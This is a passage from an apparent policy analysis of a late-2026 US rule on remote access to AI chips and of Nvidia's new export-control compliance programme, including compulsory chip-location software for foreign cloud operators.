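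BIS also says data centres, foreign foundries and chip exporters must perform "robust due diligence" on their customers, including on who directly or indirectly owns them.

Another provision applies regardless of what the seller knows. It now requires a licence for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because BIS considers the risk of diversion there too high. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements. An American cloud company can therefore still equip its own data centre in Johor without this licence, but a Malaysian competitor there needs one.

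The limit for "significant" computing power is 12,000,000 units of total processing performance. BIS calculates this for a chip by taking its peak speed in trillions of operations a second and multiplying by the length, in bits, of the numbers it is working with. Nvidia's specifications for the fastest version of the H100 give about 989 trillion operations a second with 16-bit numbers:

989 × 16 ≈ 15,800 units per chip

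12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

It takes fewer of the newer chips to reach the limit. A B200, from the generation after the H100, is rated at about 36,000 units, so roughly 330 are enough. Operators can't avoid the limit by dividing the chips among buildings, because BIS adds together data centres that are linked to share work.

At $25,000 each, 760 H100s cost $19 million. At the speed assumed in the earlier examples, they would take more than ten years to complete a training run of 10^26 operations, so the BIS limit is far below what a leading developer uses for its largest models. A limit this low makes sense if the aim includes stopping Chinese companies from running advanced models, or training smaller ones, on rented chips. But it is still nearly 50 times the 16 H100s that the criminal group in the earlier example needed.

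Responsibility also continues after the sale. If a data centre begins to provide this much computing power to Chinese-headquartered companies, its owner or operator must get a licence, even if it had no such customers when the chips arrived. Data centres that already served these companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one or "face future export restrictions".

| Company | What it has to find out | What it may have to do |
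|---|---|---|
| Chip maker or server maker that exports | Who owns the data centre and whom it will serve | Get a licence or refuse the sale |
| Data centre abroad | Who owns its large customers, for as long as it serves them | Get a licence or stop serving them |
| Foundry | Who designed the chip, where the designer and its parent are based, and how large the chip is | Get a licence or refuse to deliver the chip |

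The rule is interim, so BIS could still change it after public comments close on 19 January 2027. It also lacks explicit backing from Congress, so a data centre could argue in court that BIS was right when it said, from 2009 onward, that cloud computing was outside its rules. Nvidia supports a law that would give the rule that backing, which it calls "statutory authorization".

### Nvidia's new compliance programme

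On 17 November, a day after BIS made the text of the rule public, Nvidia announced a board committee on national security and export controls. Three directors sit on it, with Suzanne Nora Johnson as chair. It must meet at least four times a year and will hire outside experts. Nvidia's existing national security and trade compliance teams now report directly to the committee as well as to the chief executive, which makes it harder for the directors to claim later that they were not informed.

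On 30 November, Nvidia said it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which it said already covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. Even if all of those were B200s, each equivalent to about 2.3 H100s by Epoch AI's measure, they would provide only about 8% as much computing power as Nvidia shipped in the last quarter of 2025.

Fleet Intelligence lets a customer verify the identity and location of its chips for BIS audits. Installation was optional when Nvidia introduced the software in late 2025. At the time, it was described as a monitoring service that also collects readings such as power use, temperature, GPU usage and errors. News reports said it would estimate location from the delay in communication with Nvidia's servers. Nvidia said the software could only read data and could not switch a GPU off.

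Rahman and Tajdari used some of these same readings to tell training from other work, so Nvidia may soon receive data from foreign neoclouds that could reveal large training runs. But in its announcement, Nvidia mentions only identity and location, and doesn't suggest that it will look for training runs or assess models.

The software alone would not have solved the Megaspeed problem. A GPU still in its box has no power and can't respond to a message, so the tool can't distinguish a chip in a warehouse in Singapore from one on a lorry to Shenzhen. That is a good reason to combine the software with site visits. Nvidia says it will continue to visit customers' sites to check that products are still where they are permitted to be. These visits aren't new, and they depend on the customer opening the boxes, but a customer would struggle to explain chips that don't respond and can't be found at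 an inspection.

The location check also doesn't show who is using a chip, which is the main subject of the November rule. Nvidia promises to apply the new rule to remote access worldwide, but to do that it will need information about its customers' customers that Fleet Intelligence doesn't provide.

Nvidia also announced changes to its management. A new chief compliance officer will report to both the chief executive and the board, though Nvidia was still considering outside candidates when it announced the job. The chief security officer now reports directly to the chief executive, and a new vice president for global intelligence leads a team of people with government experience. It is too early to tell whether these changes will make it easier to act on warnings like the ones about Megaspeed or do little more than improve the records of the same decisions.

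The change is in tension with Nvidia's statement of August 2025, in which the company accepted monitoring as long as it was optional. Fleet Intelligence is now compulsory for foreign neoclouds. Nvidia can reply that the software has no kill switch and that it is a condition of doing business with the company, not a secret function in the chip. But Nvidia now requires a location check for some customers, so it can hardly object in principle when Congress proposes one for all exports.

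### Rules, investigations or commercial interest?

All of these could explain Nvidia's changes, and the dates help only a little because so much happened within three weeks.

Commercial interest is the weakest explanation for the programme's timing. Nvidia had the same reasons to protect its reputation and foreign sales in 2023, yet foreign neoclouds didn't have to prove where their chips were until November 2026. If anything, strict checks reduce its orders. But commercial interest does help explain the programme's form. A Malaysian neocloud now needs a licence, and BIS will presumably be more willing to grant one if Nvidia can show where the neocloud's existing chips are. Tracking chips may therefore let Nvidia keep selling in markets it would otherwise lose. A voluntary system also gives it an argument against a stricter one designed by Congress.

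The November rule gave Nvidia a legal reason to learn more about its customers, but it doesn't require the company's Fleet Intelligence software. Nvidia had developed the software a year earlier, while the Chip Security Act was pending in Congress, so the pending bill may have influenced Nvidia more than the rule did.

The best evidence suggests that the investigations prompted Nvidia's changes. Nvidia dropped Megaspeed after learning of a federal investigation and meeting obstruction at its data centres. It announced the compliance programme in the week that Huang was due to testify (Dille, 2026, *Nvidia announces expanded export control and national security programs*). The rule probably came when it did for a similar reason. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls it the first policy response to the Nvidia scandal, although companies had long expected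 something like it. According to *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release. That was unusual, and it suggests that the pressure came from above BIS.

The legal duty changed little until someone began to examine how companies met it, as was also true for American banks before the Bank of Boston penalty. Still, investigators could ask Nvidia about diversion only because export controls had made it illegal.

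Comparing Nvidia with AMD would help test this explanation. AMD sells competing chips under the same rule, but senators have not spent three hours questioning its chief executive about smuggling. If AMD also introduces compulsory location checks in 2027, the rule probably explains more of Nvidia's changes. If it doesn't, Nvidia was mostly responding to being investigated, and may relax the changes when Congress loses interest.

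### Which duties moved

Of the five duties a chip maker could have, the duty to know its customers has changed the most. In 2022 it mostly concerned the buyer named in an export order. It now also covers the buyer's owners and, for large data centres, the companies that rent the chips. Much of this work has gone to companies other than Nvidia. Foundries have to check chip designers, and data centres abroad have to keep checking their tenants, which only the data centres can do every day.

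The duty to know where chips are has moved too, but mainly through Nvidia's own policy. Nvidia provides software that checks the chips' locations, its foreign neocloud customers have to run it, and BIS can use the results in an audit. Nvidia could drop this requirement on its own unless Congress passes the Chip Security Act or BIS makes it a condition of licences.

BIS has placed some limits on what customers do with chips. A data centre abroad may need a licence before it rents a large amount of computing power to a Chinese-headquartered company. This duty falls on the cloud provider, much as supporters of cloud duties recommend, and requires no special function in the chip. The controls have not moved the duty to check models before they run or the duty to pay for the harm models do. Fines for illegal exports go to the government and depend on where the chips went.

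None of the new duties concerns how a model behaves. The November rule comes closest, by exempting commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers, because BIS doesn't consider them the same threat to national security. A data centre that relies on this exemption has to know roughly what its customer's system is for, but not whether the system is accurate, whether users can misuse it or whether anyone has tested it.

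The reasons behind the rule are closer to AI safety than its requirements are. BIS worries that advanced models could help people build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks, dangers that developers also test for. But the licence depends on where the customer is headquartered.

The new checks could eventually help with model safety. A data centre that has to identify the ultimate owner of every large customer could also ask that customer for a safety licence, if a law created one. The know-your-customer scheme that Egan and Heim proposed would need similar records. But those records would have to include American customers, whom the November rule gives data centres no reason to examine in the same way.

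For now, export law is moving away from controlling models. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 put the weights of the most advanced private models under export control, alongside the chips. It restricted where developers could send those weights, whether or not the models were safe, but BIS never enforced it. In November 2026 BIS formally removed the control on weights, in the same document that made data centres responsible for their tenants.
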